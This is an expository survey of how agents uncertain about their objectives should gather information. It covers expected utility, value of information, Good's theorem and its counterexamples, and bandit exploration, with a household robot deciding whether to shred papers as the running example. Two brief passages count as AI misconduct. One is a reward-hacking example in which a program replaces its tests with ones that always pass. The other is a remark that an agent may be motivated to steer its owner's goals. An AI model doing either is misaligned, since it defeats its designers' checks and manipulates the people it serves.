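# Information-gathering actions by agents with uncertain objectives

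## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about its objective

An information-gathering action is one that an agent chooses at least partly for the evidence it expects the action to produce. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. For example, a doctor orders a blood test before prescribing a drug, and an oil company drills a test well before it builds a platform. Both know their objective, which is whatever their actions should achieve, but lack some fact about the world. A less familiar problem arises when an agent is uncertain about the objective itself. A student may be unsure which career to want, and a household robot may have the job of doing what its owner wants without knowing what that is. Such an agent may have reason to act in order to find out what its objective is.

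Decision theorists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on parts of this problem, often under different names. Most of them share a small vocabulary, which a single example can introduce.

### A box of old papers

A household robot comes across a box of old papers in the hall. It has two *actions* open to it: shred the papers or leave them. An *outcome* is the state of affairs that an action brings about, in this case a heap of shreds or an intact box. A *reward function* gives every outcome a number, higher for better. (Economists and philosophers usually say "utility function", and for present purposes the two terms do the same job.)

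Suppose a robot can either shred a box of papers or leave it alone. It has two candidate reward functions and does not know which is right. Under the first, the owner wants the papers gone, and shredding them is worth +10. Under the second, the owner wants them kept, and shredding them is worth −40, because destroying documents such as a birth certificate can't be undone. Leaving the box alone is worth 0 under both.

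A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. The robot's credence that the owner wants the papers gone is 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the other possibility. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of its rewards under each candidate objective, each multiplied by the credence in that objective.

| Action | Owner wants papers gone (0.7) | Owner wants papers kept (0.3) | Expected utility |
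|---|---|---|---|
| Shred | +10 | −40 | 7 − 12 = −5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the basic slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Leaving the papers has an expected utility of 0 and shredding them has −5, so the robot leaves them. It thinks the owner probably wants them gone, but shredding papers the owner wants to keep would be four times as bad as shredding unwanted ones would be good. The two acts would have equal expected utility if the robot's credence that the owner wants the papers gone were 0.8.

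*Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising credences when evidence comes in. It multiplies each old credence by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were true, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the box turns out to be beside the recycling bin, where owners leave papers 60% of the time if they want them gone and 20% of the time if they want them kept. The products are 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the credence that the owner wants the papers gone rises to 0.42/0.48, or 0.875. Shredding now has an expected utility of 8.75 − 5 = +3.75, so the robot should shred the papers.

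Bayes' theorem doesn't require the hypotheses to be simple. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies it to whole reward functions. The paper assumes that an expert picks an action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value to the expert, then computes how probable each candidate reward function is given the expert's observed actions.

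### Three kinds of doubt

The robot could hesitate for several different reasons, which are easy to confuse. One is uncertainty about the world. The robot might know that the owner wants recyclable paper in the recycling, but not whether this paper is recyclable, and so not know which bin to use. Mathematically, this uncertainty is in the probabilities of outcomes, and the reward function stays fixed.

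The owner may also have made up their mind about the papers without telling the robot. The goal is then fixed but hidden, and the robot is uncertain which reward function is the right one. Formally, this is just more uncertainty about the world, since what the owner wants is a fact like any other. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats a person's goal as an unobserved part of the state of the world, so standard methods for acting on partial observations apply.

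He nevertheless keeps the goal separate from the physical environment, because an agent with unlimited data can learn how its environment works but cannot learn the goal from data alone. It must also assume something about how people's goals show up in their behaviour. The figures of 60% and 20% for the recycling bin were such an assumption. A forgetful owner who puts treasured letters down anywhere would leave the same box in the same place. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that many combinations of a reward function and a way of acting on it explain the same observed behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations does not generally identify the true one.

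The remaining possibility is that the owner has not decided. They might keep the letters and throw out the bills, or they might not have thought about the box in years. If the goal has not yet formed, there may be no fact about it for the robot to discover, and it is unclear what a credence of 0.7 would be about. It could be a forecast of the owner's eventual decision, but that may depend on what happens in the meantime, including what the robot does.

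Someone who doesn't know their own tastes may still have a fixed objective, even though it can seem unsettled. Hadfield-Menell discusses a coffee drinker who has to try several coffees to find out which they like. In his model, each kind of coffee has a fixed expected value to the drinker, so the drinker already has a goal but doesn't yet know what it is.

Other cases are harder to classify. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman called Alice who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Perhaps she mentioned toast to impress her friends, or perhaps she means it but gives in to cake in weak moments. In both cases Alice has a true reward function, and the paper's method looks for a range of candidates broad enough to include it. But Alice may not have settled how she wants to eat, and what she says and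 eats would look much the same if she hadn't. How to act for an unsettled goal is a separate problem, discussed under "Acting for a goal one has not yet settled on". Until then, this report assumes that the owner of the papers has a definite wish that the robot does not know.

### When uncertainty about the goal makes no difference

An agent that is uncertain about its goal often behaves no differently from one that knows its goal. If it cannot learn anything more about its reward function, it behaves exactly as if the average of the candidate reward functions were its known reward, so its uncertainty doesn't make it hesitate or ask more questions.

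The proof takes two lines. Write $R_i$ for the candidate reward functions, $p_i$ for the agent's credences in them, and $P(o \mid a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $o$. The expected utility of $a$ is then

$$\sum_i p_i \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, R_i(o) \;=\; \sum_o P(o \mid a) \sum_i p_i R_i(o)$$

$$=\; \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, \bar{R}(o), \qquad \text{where } \bar{R}(o) = \sum_i p_i R_i(o).$$

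The first expression is the value of an action to an agent that is uncertain which candidate reward function is correct, and the last is its value to an agent that knows its reward function is the average, $\bar{R}$. The two are equal for every action, so both agents rank their actions identically. The proof uses only linearity of expectation, which here means changing the order of two sums.

The expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5 for shredding the box of papers and 0 for leaving it intact, so the robot leaves it alone. A robot whose manufacturer had specified a reward of −5 for shredding this box would be certain about its objective and would also leave the papers alone.

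The result also covers agents that act repeatedly. Ramachandran and Amir proved it for a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent might meet. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in the different situations. Each weight is how often the agent can expect to be in that situation, with later visits counting for less. The weights depend on the policy and on how the world works, but not on the rewards. The total is therefore again linear in the rewards, so averaging a policy's total over the possible reward functions gives the same number as computing its total under the average reward function. Their proof assumes a finite number of situations. Schwarzer and colleagues extend it to infinitely many, provided that total reward stays within bounds, and show that a policy is best under the spread of reward functions if and only if it is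 best for their average.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Probabilities, weights, sums* makes the point another way, using an agent told to maximise 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂. The 0.5s could be probabilities that each function is the right one, or weights for how much each one matters. If the agent will learn nothing further about its reward, it should act the same way under either reading. In a second household, two people share the box. One wants the papers gone, the other wants them kept, and the robot gives their wishes weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Shredding again comes to −5. The difference between the households matters only when the robot can ask. An answer could settle the matter in the first household, but the robot would learn nothing by asking in the second because it already knows what both people want.

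An agent that can observe its own reward falls outside the theorem, because it can learn its objective. As a reader commented under the post, a real person would do something on which R₁ and R₂ disagree, measure the resulting reward, and work out the weights. The robot with the box cannot learn this way. If it shreds the papers, it sees the same heap of shreds under R₁ and R₂, and the loss of 40 falls on the owner.

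An agent that maximises the average of its candidate reward functions, rather than the likeliest one, may choose an action that none of them ranks first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a program that books flights for Alice, at toy prices: $1 for nine hours in the air, $2 for five, $6 for two or $9 for one. Alice has said she wants the shortest flight, which they represent as a loss of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, represented as a loss of 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The first reward function selects the $9 flight and the second the $1 flight. If each has a credence of 0.5, the average is a loss of 5 per dollar and 5 per hour. The $2 flight then scores −35, the $6 flight −40, and the other two −50 each. A program that cannot consult Alice should therefore book the $2 flight, although neither reward function ranks it first. Krasheninnikov and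 colleagues would have the program check with Alice before booking.

Averaging also has the weakness of requiring the candidate utility functions to share a scale. Multiplying or dividing all of a utility function's numbers by ten ordinarily leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it can change which action has the highest average across candidates. If the "wants them kept" function is divided by ten, wrongly shredding the papers scores −4 instead of −40. That function still ranks leaving the papers above shredding them, but the average for shredding becomes 7 − 1.2 = +5.8, so the agent shreds them. Craig Boutilier (2003), a computer scientist who has examined this kind of averaging under the name "expected expected utility", warns that the decisions it yields are sensitive in ways that call for care. Using +10 and −40 therefore assumes that the harm in one case is four times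 the benefit in the other, and that assumption needs to be justified.

### Where the doubt starts to matter

The proof assumes that $P(o \mid a)$ does not depend on $i$, meaning that the probabilities of what happens after each action are the same whichever reward function is the true one. This may hold in an empty house, but it fails when the owner is home, because an owner who wants the papers kept is much more likely to shout when the shredder starts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls the averaging result well known and points out that it depends on the agent being unable to learn more about its reward. A person reaching for a machine's off switch breaks that condition, because the reaching is evidence about what the person wants.

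A robot with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 and a robot that knows the reward for shredding is −5 behave the same until evidence about the goal becomes available. At first, both leave the box. If both then notice that it stands beside the recycling bin, the first robot revises its credence from 0.7 to 0.875, which raises its expected reward for shredding to +3.75, so it shreds. The second has nothing to revise and still leaves the box.

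The first robot's behaviour can also differ before the evidence arrives, if the robot expects it. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an agent that is initially uncertain of its true reward function and learns it later. The best course balances the reward the agent can expect in the meantime against the reward it will still be able to obtain once it knows the function. Shredding does badly on the second count because it leaves the agent nothing to decide. The value-of-information theorem concerns how much effort or delay an agent should accept to get such evidence.

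Uncertainty about objectives is a practical matter for AI because designers rarely manage to write down what they want. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, observed that acquiring a person's full utility function is often not feasible, partly because there are so many outcomes to score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, add that users have only an implicit understanding of their own objective. Written objectives can also contain crude mistakes. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and that can get a high score by replacing the tests with ones that always pass. Some researchers therefore propose machines that treat their instructions as evidence about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell illustrates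 the idea with a coffee-making robot whose designer scored drinks on taste, cost and caffeine, and tested the scoring only where every supplier was legal. A robot that took the score literally would favour cheap black-market beans, but one that treated it as evidence should be unsure about them, because the score is weak evidence about a case the designer never tested. By the averaging result, however, this uncertainty gives the robot no advantage over a well-chosen fixed penalty unless it also has some way to find out what the designer wants.

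## When evidence is worth what it costs

Gathering evidence about an objective usually has drawbacks. The owner of the papers may be at work and dislike interruptions, and a student who tries out a career for a year gives up whatever else they could have done in that time. To decide whether to gather evidence, an agent has to estimate how much the evidence would improve its choice. That expected improvement is the *value of information*. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that it is never negative under certain assumptions. Under those assumptions, an agent that can get evidence without any drawbacks can expect to do at least as well by getting it before choosing. If there are drawbacks, the agent should weigh them against the expected improvement.

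### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. One estimate of its chances uses only the information that the champion jockey will ride it, and another uses everything known about the race. Under the theory of probability Ayer was criticising, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is hard to explain why a bettor should prefer the better-informed one. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good's explanation was practical: a bettor with more evidence can expect a higher payoff.

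The proof compares two numbers, the value of choosing now and the value of choosing after some evidence $e$ has come in. As before, $p_i$ is the agent's credence in candidate reward function $R_i$. Write $U_i(a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ if $R_i$ is the right one. An agent that chooses now takes the action with the best average:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_i p_i\, U_i(a).$$

An agent that waits will update its credences to $P(i \mid e)$ and then take whichever action is best by those new credences. It doesn't yet know which evidence it will see, so it averages over the possibilities:

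$$V_{\text{wait}} = \sum_e P(e) \max_a \sum_i P(i \mid e)\, U_i(a) = \sum_e \max_a \sum_i p_i\, P(e \mid i)\, U_i(a).$$

The second step is Bayes' theorem, which lets $p_i P(e \mid i)$ replace $P(e)P(i \mid e)$. Since the probabilities $P(e \mid i)$ sum to 1 over all the possible evidence, $V_{\text{now}}$ can take the same form:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e \sum_i p_i\, P(e \mid i)\, U_i(a).$$

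The two expressions now differ only in the order of "max" and "sum over $e$". Let $a^*$ be the best single action for an agent that chooses now. For each piece of evidence $e$, the best action given that evidence does at least as well as $a^*$, because $a^*$ is one of the options. Summing over $e$ gives $V_{\text{wait}} \ge V_{\text{now}}$. The two values are equal only if a single action is best whatever the evidence turns out to be.

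Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares gathering information to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximise total income could impose one tax regime on the whole country, or pick the best regime for each state separately. The second policy can't produce a lower total, because the government can still pick the same regime everywhere. Each state corresponds to one thing the agent might learn.

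Good had several forerunners. He acknowledged textbooks by Raiffa and Schlaifer and by Lindley, and Leonard Savage had proved a version of the theorem in 1954. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey sketched it in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, whose 1931 paper considers a long series of bets. Torsell illustrates her argument with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins 30%, and the bag averages 50%. A bettor who sees each coin's colour can still place the bets she would have placed without seeing it, so she cannot expect to do worse, and she can expect to do better if the colour ever changes which bet is best. Hosiasson's result covers a narrower range of decisions than Good's, but the mathematics is the same.

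For an agent with an uncertain objective, the most useful special case is evidence that reveals the true reward function completely. The inequality becomes

$$\sum_i p_i \max_a U_i(a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i p_i\, U_i(a).$$

The right-hand side is the agent's expected reward if it will never learn more and so acts on the average of its candidate reward functions. The left-hand side is its expected reward if it learns which one is right before acting. The difference is the most expected reward it should give up to find out. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) contains a proof like Good's for an agent that acts repeatedly and can consult more or fewer of its past observations.

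### What an answer about the papers is worth

Without further evidence, the robot leaves the box alone, for an expected reward of 0. Suppose it can phone the owner and will get a truthful answer. With probability 0.7 the owner wants the papers gone, and the robot shreds them for +10. With probability 0.3 the owner wants them kept, and the robot leaves them for 0. Its expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so asking is worth 7 before subtracting any penalty for making the call. The robot should call if that penalty is less than 7, in the same units as the +10 and the −40. If the penalty is 2, calling gives an expected reward of 5. If it is 8, calling gives −1, so the robot should leave the box alone without calling.

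Answers can also be wrong. An owner in a hurry may be thinking of a different box. Suppose that, whichever way the owner feels, the answer is right 80% of the time. The probability that the owner wants the papers gone and says so is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The probability that the owner wants them kept but says they can go is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the robot hears "gone", its credence rises to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, which is above the 0.8 at which shredding starts to pay. If it hears "keep", its credence falls to about 0.37 and it leaves the box. The expected reward is therefore

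$$0.56 \times 10 - 0.06 \times 40 = 5.6 - 2.4 = 3.2.$$

An unreliable answer is worth less than half as much as a truthful one. It is still worth having at any cost below 3.2, even though 6 times in 100 it will lead the robot to shred papers the owner wanted. The theorem describes what an agent can expect before it gets an answer, so a particular answer can still mislead it.

If the answer is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing. Shredding when the answer is "gone" would bring 0.42 × 10 − 0.12 × 40 = −0.6, so the robot would leave the box whichever answer it heard. With these stakes, the answer can change what the robot does only if it is right more than about 63% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to evidence that nobody supplies on purpose, such as whether the box stood beside the recycling bin. Before the robot looked, looking was worth 0.42 × 10 − 0.06 × 40 = 1.8. *Rational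 Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes software assistants that estimate a similar value before they ask a user a question.

### Why removing uncertainty is not enough

Another way to rate a question is by how much uncertainty it removes. Uncertainty is usually measured by *entropy*, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a question with a known answer has 0. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines *expected information gain* as the average reduction in uncertainty that an agent expects from an action. Like the value of information, expected information gain is never negative for an ideal Bayesian, but the two measures can rank questions in opposite orders.

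Suppose the robot also doesn't know whether the owner prefers tea or coffee, and thinks each equally likely. Asking would give it one bit of information about what the owner wants, if the answer is truthful. Asking about the papers would give it only 0.88 bits, because its credences there are 0.7 and 0.3. But knowing which drink the owner prefers wouldn't help the robot decide what to do with the box.

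| Question to the owner | Expected information gain (bits) | Value for the choice about the box |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, truthful answer | 0.88 | 7 |
| Papers, answer right 80% of the time | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| Papers, answer right 60% of the time | 0.02 | 0 |
| Tea or coffee, truthful answer | 1.00 | 0 |

Some systems choose questions by entropy alone. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* (2025) gives a yes-or-no question its highest score when the two answers split the remaining possibilities evenly. This is reasonable if the task is to identify the true possibility, because ruling out any other possibility is then progress. The same rule would make the robot ask about tea. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has an example closer to uncertain objectives. Its agent can accept a penalty to see how much reward a situation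 carries, and has no reason to do so in situations it will pass through whatever it does. It might learn a good deal about its reward function there, but nothing it could act on.

More information does guarantee at least as much value in one special case, which the statistician David Blackwell studied in 1951. One source of evidence is a *garbling* of another if adding random noise to the second would produce the first. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives the example of a teacher who writes down an exam date and a short-sighted pupil who copies it. The pupil's copy cannot be more informative about the date than the original. Similarly, flipping the 80% answer one time in three turns it into the 60% answer. The less noisy source is worth at least as much to every expected-utility maximiser, whatever the decision or the agent's credences. Ye points out that no such general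 rule holds for entropy. In many pairs of questions, including the ones about papers and drinks, neither is a garbling of the other, and which is worth more depends on the decision.

### Agents that dislike risk

The proof assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, has exact numerical credences, and will recognise the evidence it receives and update on it by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that the evidence is free, that getting it does not alter the outcomes, and that the robot will value those outcomes afterwards as it does now. Philosophers have found cases against each of these assumptions.

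Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory drops the first assumption. One way to compute ordinary expected utility is to start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory replaces each of those probabilities $p$ with a weight $r(p)$. A cautious agent might use $r(p) = p^2$, which gives less weight to the chance of doing well. Her theory counts this as a rational attitude to risk.

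Consider a cautious robot with this risk function and a free answer that is right 80% of the time. If it hears "gone", its credence is 0.903, and shredding scores −40 + 50 × 0.903² ≈ +0.8. That beats leaving the box, so it will shred. Now consider how this looks before it asks. Overall it faces a 0.06 chance of −40, a 0.38 chance of 0 and a 0.56 chance of +10, which scores

$$-40 + 40 \times 0.94^2 + 10 \times 0.56^2 \approx -1.5.$$

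If the cautious robot doesn't ask and leaves the box, it scores 0. It should therefore refuse the free answer, because it foresees that it would act on the answer in a way it now considers too risky. It should still ask if the answer would be fully truthful, since asking would then score 10 × 0.7² = 4.9. In Ye's example with two lotteries and the same risk function, a free experiment lowers the agent's score from about 0.28 to 0.14.

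The premise that fails here is the *independence axiom* of standard decision theory. It requires that anyone who prefers one prize to another also prefers a gamble on the first to an otherwise identical gamble on the second. Many people violate it in the choices known as the Allais paradox. Ahmed and Salow's version uses a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on the numbers 2 to 11 to one that pays $1 million on the numbers 1 to 11. If both gambles also pay $1 million on every number from 12 to 100, most people switch to the second, which now guarantees $1 million.

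Suppose they can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two options in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, the two pairs offer the same choice, so anyone who chooses the same way in both must go against one of their original preferences. They therefore have a reason not to look in at least one of the pairs.

Some see avoiding free evidence as a serious problem for the decision theories that allow such preferences, and Ye lists Wakker and Briggs among them. In a traditional argument for this view, a bookmaker charges people a dollar for *not* telling them whether the number is above 11. People with Allais preferences would pay the dollar and end up with a gamble they could have had for free.

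Ahmed and Salow collect several replies. One is that no such bookmakers exist. Another is that the gamble was never really available for free, because the person knew they would choose differently after looking. More fundamentally, evidence can mislead, and a theory that takes risk aversion seriously may give that danger more weight than expected utility theory does. Ahmed and Salow conclude that the appeal of free evidence is not a neutral starting point for defending the independence axiom. The example of the cautious robot supports this conclusion. The danger the robot wants to avoid is real, and the disagreement is over whether a 6% chance of losing 40 should count as a loss of exactly 2.4.

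### Credences without exact values

A robot or its designer usually can't justify a credence as precise as 0.7, so some philosophers represent an uncertain agent by a set of credences rather than a single one. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) uses a puzzle about a coin to show how such an agent can come to avoid evidence.

Suppose Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim A is true. The bettor knows nothing about A, so her credence in it covers everything between 0 and 1. Jack paints over the coin and labels one side "A" and the other "not A", with the true label on the heads side. The bettor may take a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails. Before the toss, her credence in heads is one half, so the bet is worth an expected $5 and she should take it. If she first sees the coin land with "A" facing up, she knows that it landed heads if and only if A is true, so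 her credence in heads now also covers everything between 0 and 1. The same happens if she sees "not A". A popular decision rule for such agents then permits her either to take the bet or to refuse it. Molinari shows that, on a natural extension of the rule, she may pay a small fee to avoid looking.

In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Steele and Bradley (2016) accept that free evidence poses a puzzle for imprecise agents. In response, they prefer decision theories that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require it to. Molinari credits them with showing that, on one version of the rule, taking free evidence is always permissible. This is much weaker than Good's conclusion, but it means that an imprecise agent need never turn free evidence down.

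The robot can also sometimes decide whether to ask without having a precise credence. Suppose its credence that the owner wants the papers gone is anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The expected reward for shredding then ranges from −10 to +5, so the robot can't tell whether to shred. But a truthful answer would raise its expected reward by at least 4 at every credence in that range, so the robot should phone if the call lowers its reward by less than that.

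### Evidence that the agent misreads

Skyrms points out that Good's agent must also be certain that it will handle the evidence properly. In his example, a prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he has no reason to want the experiment. A less dramatic case is a robot that believes whatever its owner tells it. If the owner's answers are right only 60% of the time, this robot will shred when it hears "gone", and asking a free question lowers its expected reward from 0 to −0.6. This is a practical problem for current systems, since *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* warns that agents built on language models are not perfect Bayesian updaters.

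Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure, in which the agent updates correctly on its evidence but cannot tell exactly what that evidence is. An observer faces an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. By glancing, she can tell the position to within one place. Suppose the hand is at 53. The glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, and two of the three are even, so her credence that the number is even becomes two thirds. She is offered a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the number is even, so she buys it and loses. If the hand had pointed to an even number, its two neighbours would have been odd, and she would have bought the matching bet on odd and lost. Before glancing she would have bought neither bet, so the free glance costs her 60 cents for certain.

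She could avoid the trap if she knew that her evidence was precisely "52 to 54", because only a hand at 53 produces that evidence. But she would then be reading the clock exactly, and she can't do that at a glance. One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow answer that this is at least debatable, and that a supposed platitude like "look before you leap" shouldn't depend on it. Another objection is that a glance would leave her most confident in the middle position. They agree that this would often remove the problem, but the problem returns, at a suitable price for the bets, whenever each neighbouring position gets a credence above one quarter.

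The theorem still holds when the premise about updating is loosened considerably. Evidence need not be a definite statement that the agent treats as certain. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to one way of updating on uncertain evidence, and Skyrms shows that it holds for almost any change of mind that the agent regards in advance as genuine learning. His test is whether the agent's current credence in a claim is $x$, supposing that its later credence will be $x$. Ulysses fails this test with the Sirens because he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but doesn't take that future conviction as a sign that they are.

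### When looking changes the outcome

Gathering evidence can do damage even when the evidence is free. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the case of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography. If she looks up the villain first, she will prefer the biography and be worse off than if she had chosen in ignorance. The robot has a similar problem if the only way to learn whether the papers matter is to read the owner's private letters.

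Ye's definition of free evidence excludes such cases because it requires that neither the experiment nor its result affect the utility of any outcome. An agent can often still use the theorem's arithmetic by subtracting the damage from the value of the evidence. If learning the truth from the letters is worth 7, and the owner's objection to the robot reading them counts for 4, then reading them is worth 7 − 4 = 3. This works less well when the damage depends on what the agent learns, because the agent must then work out the value of each action separately for each result.

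Other cases involve someone who predicts whether the agent will look. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if he expected the player to take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. *Evidential* decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be that one had chosen it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. If the player can look inside first, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. On this theory, agreeing to look is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, and she should refuse. Skyrms argues that *causal* decision theory, which rates acts by what they cause, avoids this problem.

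Schwarz disagrees, and offers a case in which the player can look out of the window to see whether it is raining before she chooses between two boxes. The weather has no bearing on what the boxes contain. If the predictor expected her to look, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If not, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. She thinks each prediction equally likely, so without looking she takes the white box, for an expected $1. Looking makes her confident that the predictor foresaw it, which misleads her into taking the black box, worth an expected 50 cents by the credences she had before looking.

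An agent is not justified in collecting evidence forever, even if the evidence is harmless. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get one more piece of free information and postpone its decision. If it always does so, it never acts. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing later, and it assumes away the loss to an agent that never chooses.

### A principle about plans

Ahmed and Salow argue that a more modest principle, *Conditionality*, holds in both the clock case and the Allais paradox. Under this principle, a rational agent makes its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. An agent that can do this can also choose the same action whatever the answer is, so it keeps all its old options and gains new ones. Its best option is therefore never worse than before. The argument assumes only a consistent ranking of options, so it applies to cautious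 agents as well as expected utility maximisers.

Conditionality doesn't require the agent to learn anything. The robot could load the papers into the shredder and leave a note asking the owner to press the button if they want the papers shredded. If the owner presses it exactly when they want that, the expected reward is 7, the same as with a truthful answer, even if the robot never finds out what the owner wanted. In the clock case, looking makes the observer's bet depend on the position of the hand in the worst possible way, so conditionality is not a reason to look.

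Ye finds this principle too weak. It does not cover evidence like the glance at the clock, which answers no single question exactly. An agent that acts at once also satisfies it by making its action depend on a question whose answer it already knows. Ye's own principle is that more informative evidence is always at least as good for an agent that is certain to be *resolute*. A resolute agent picks the best plan for using the evidence before it arrives and then sticks to that plan.

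If the owner's answer is right 80% of the time, the cautious robot's best plan before asking is to leave the box whatever the owner says, which scores 0. A resolute robot can ask, hear "gone" and still leave the box, so asking does it no harm. The robot that refused to ask expected to abandon that plan once it heard the answer. The observer at the clock can likewise protect herself by resolving to buy neither bet.

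Whether rational agents should be resolute is disputed. Defenders hold that someone who judges a plan best should carry it out. Critics reply that it is irrational to choose what one no longer prefers merely because of an earlier plan, and Ye describes the critics' view as dominant among those who write about the value of evidence. The principle does not depend on who is right, because it covers only agents that are in fact resolute, and Ye notes that a commitment device could make an agent resolute. The principle preserves much of the theorem, but the resolute robot ignores the answer it receives, so it neither loses nor gains anything by asking.

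### When learning changes what counts as good

Good's proof uses the same utilities on both sides of the inequality. Molinari makes this assumption explicit by not counting evidence as free if it alters the agent's utility function. The assumption is easy to accept for a doctor who orders a blood test, since the result changes her beliefs about the patient but not her wish to cure them. It also holds for the robot as described so far, because the owner's answer shifts the robot's credences between two candidate reward functions without changing the functions themselves.

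It is much less secure when the evidence concerns a goal that is still open to change. Suppose the robot's phone call prompts the owner to look through the box for the first time in years, and half of those who would have wanted the papers gone decide to keep them. The robot now shreds in 35% of cases instead of 70%, and its expected reward falls from 7 to 3.5. Judged by the owner's earlier wishes, the call caused a loss of 3.5, but judged by their new wishes it caused none, since every owner gets what they now want. (An agent that can predict such effects may have an incentive to exploit them, as discussed in "When the agent can steer what it learns about its goal".) A student can change her own goals in the same way. If a trial year in a law firm leaves her caring more about money and less about free time, she may be glad of the year by her new standards and have good reason to avoid it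 by her old ones. The theorem measures the gain from evidence on a single scale, and it gives her no way to choose between her old standards and her new ones.

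## Exploration and active learning, and how uncertainty about the goal differs

Good's theorem treats gathering information and acting as separate steps, but a single action often does both. Someone who tries a new restaurant gets a dinner and also learns how good the restaurant is, which may improve many later dinners. *Exploration* means giving up some expected reward now to learn which actions will bring more reward later. *Exploitation* means choosing the action that looks best on the evidence so far. Most exploration theory assumes that the agent finds out how good each result was. An agent that is uncertain about its objective often doesn't, so it can't learn its goal just by trying things.

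### Slot machines with unknown payouts

The standard model of exploration is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler who wants the largest total payout from a machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at its own fixed average rate. The gambler doesn't know the rates and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. Choosing which of several advertisements to show each visitor to a website is the same problem.

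Suppose an agent chooses between two arms each round. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent's credence that it gives 1 is 0.4. With one round left, the agent should choose the known arm, because the unknown arm's expected reward is only 0.4. With two rounds left, it should try the unknown arm first. If that arm gives 1, the agent chooses it again for a total of 2. If it gives 0, the agent switches and ends up with 0.5. The expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 1.0 for choosing the known arm twice.

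Trying the unknown arm lowers the agent's expected reward in the first round by 0.1, but gives it a 0.4 chance of earning an extra 0.5 in the second, which is worth 0.2. Every further round adds another 0.2. With $n$ rounds left, the expected total is $0.7n - 0.3$ if the agent tries the unknown arm first and $0.5n$ if it never does. Over ten rounds, that is 6.7 compared with 5.

An agent that never explores can get stuck. Russo and colleagues simulate three arms that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A *greedy* agent always picks the arm with the highest estimated success rate. If it starts with the worst arm and succeeds twice, its estimate for that arm rises above the 50% it expects from the others. Since that arm keeps succeeding about 70% of the time, the agent may never try another. A simple remedy is to pick an arm at random every so often, but these random picks test arms that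 are almost certainly bad as often as arms that might be good.

### Rules for exploring

In the two-arm example, the agent can work out the best plan exactly. Larger problems have too many possible histories for that, so researchers have looked for simpler rules.

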